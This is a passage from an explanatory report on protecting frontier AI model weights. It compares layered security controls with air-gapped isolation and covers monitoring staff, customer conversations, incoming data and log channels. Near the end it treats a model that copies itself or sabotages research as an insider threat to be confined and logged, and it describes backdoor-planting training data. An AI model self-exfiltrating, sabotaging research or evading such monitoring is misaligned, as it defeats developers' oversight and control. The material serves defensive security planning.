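The insider threats above give employers a reason to monitor people closely. NIST's standard controls, which the SL5 draft builds on, recommend combining computer records with information from human resources, because conflicts with colleagues and long-running resentment precede some insider crimes. But most resentful employees steal nothing, so the base-rate problem applies to them too. A false alarm can damage someone's career, and staff may stop complaining to human resources if they know a complaint could count against them.

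The law may also prevent some of this monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues list its feasibility in California and Illinois as an open question. California law gives employees rights over their personal data, and Illinois requires consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans. California's rules matter because several leading AI developers have their headquarters there.

Monitoring also raises privacy concerns for customers, because checks for extraction and hidden data require access to their prompts and the model's answers. A store of these conversations would attract thieves, and some customers buy services that promise not to keep them. A developer can limit the harm by having software search the conversations, letting staff read only those it flags, and deleting the rest after a few weeks. Deletion makes slow thefts harder to investigate, since the evidence may be gone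 by the time anyone suspects a theft.

### Layered controls or isolation

Developers can respond to these weaknesses by adding more layers of monitoring and access control while the company stays connected to the internet. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 such controls against 31 highly feasible kinds of attack. Alternatively, developers can isolate the model, so that its security depends less on detecting theft.

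The SL5 draft applies isolation to a whole research operation. It puts development on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network, and keeps the weights in enclaves inside that network. Sites can connect to each other only through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies isolation to running a finished model. It divides the site into separate parts joined by data diodes, which physically carry data in only one direction. A basic diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, so no signal can travel back. Prompts can enter through one diode and answers can leave through another. An intruder on the outgoing side can't use that link to send commands to the model, but the diode doesn't check what the answers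 contain.

| | Layered controls (SL3) | Isolated research (SL5 draft) | Isolated inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers addressed | Organised criminals and insiders | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The most advanced states |
| Effect on research | Extra approvals and reviews | No internet connection; all work in secured rooms; only signed code near the weights | Little, since the site only runs trained models |
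| Effect on service | Public service can continue | No public service from the site | Limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry |
| Time needed | 6 to 12 months | Ready to activate by 2028 or 2029 | Buildable with existing technology, but detailed design still to start |
| Main uncertainty | How well the controls work together against a real thief | Staff vetting, chip security and screening of incoming data | Whether a complete site works as designed |

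Layered controls are the obvious first step because they stop the more common attackers and let the company keep operating. RAND published the framework in August 2026, so a company that started implementing it immediately would finish between February and August 2027. Simulated thefts would be better evidence that the controls work than a completed checklist, which shows only that they exist.

SL3 isn't designed to stop the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such attackers could probably find a flaw in one of the 262 controls, or someone to bribe. A physical limit or a missing cable doesn't depend on detecting them. This is the strongest argument for isolation, and it is convincing for the most capable models.

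Isolation is much more disruptive. The imaginary developer could run an SL5 model in a rented cloud or at a partner's site only if those sites met every SL5 requirement. Thiergart said in 2025 that engineers don't want to move to remote data centres, that US security clearances take too long, and that AI companies rely heavily on foreign staff. She also said it was an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at all under SL5. RAND partly answers this by recommending its data centre only for national security, emergency services and trials.

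Some customers might prefer an isolated service. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, treats air-gapped AI as a strategic necessity because of concerns about privacy and control over data in the cloud. A military planner may accept fixed software and slow updates in exchange for that privacy and control, but few people using a chatbot to plan a holiday would.

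Much of the design is also unfinished. The SL5 draft is version 0.1 and covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. It lets a company's own security chief certify a site, but leaves open whether that gives any real assurance. Comer and Young (2026) used a method from safety engineering to plan an AI data centre that could resist attacks by a state in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They concluded that turning a general design into an accurate one requires specialists, so a company probably can't just copy a standard plan.

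Companies may not manage all this alone. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, without extra effort, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems can automate AI research. The standard is mainly meant for when AI systems have that ability.

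A developer can combine the two approaches by isolating its best internal model and protecting its public models with layered controls. This works well if the internal model is far more dangerous than the public ones. But if the developer releases nearly the same model a few months later, a thief can wait and steal the less protected copy. Anthropic appears to be moving gradually towards isolation. It said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and its roadmap includes isolated environments for inference.

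### What an isolated site still has to monitor

Isolation keeps outsiders away from the weights, but authorised people and programs still work inside. They can sabotage a model without sending anything out, or smuggle out small secrets. The SL5 draft therefore requires monitoring of staff and outgoing traffic as well as physical barriers. It also calls for regular tests in which someone tries to get data out, because limits on outgoing data may not work as designed.

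The model itself needs monitoring too. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself or sabotage research as an insider threat. They propose that it run its experiments on confined machines outside the enclaves, away from the weights, where the company can record what its programs do.

Incoming data can carry an attack, such as training examples that plant a backdoor. Under the draft, the company holds all incoming data in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything suspicious. The company also records which version of the screening software checked each item, so that it can recheck old data when the software improves. According to the draft, no current screening can reliably stop a skilled attacker.

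Monitoring should be easier inside an enclave because less happens there. If only approved programs can run, any other program is worth an alarm. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, an enclave with 10,000 sessions a day produces ten false alarms a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. The million sessions considered earlier produce 1,000 at the same rate.

The logs should stay inside as well, which rules out XDR products that run only in the vendor's cloud. Sending out 50 GB of logs a day would give an intruder a channel large enough to carry a terabyte of weights in 20 days. It is safer to analyse the logs on site and send out only short alerts in a fixed format. New detection rules must also pass the screening for incoming data, so the site may have to wait for a rule against an attack that connected companies can already detect.
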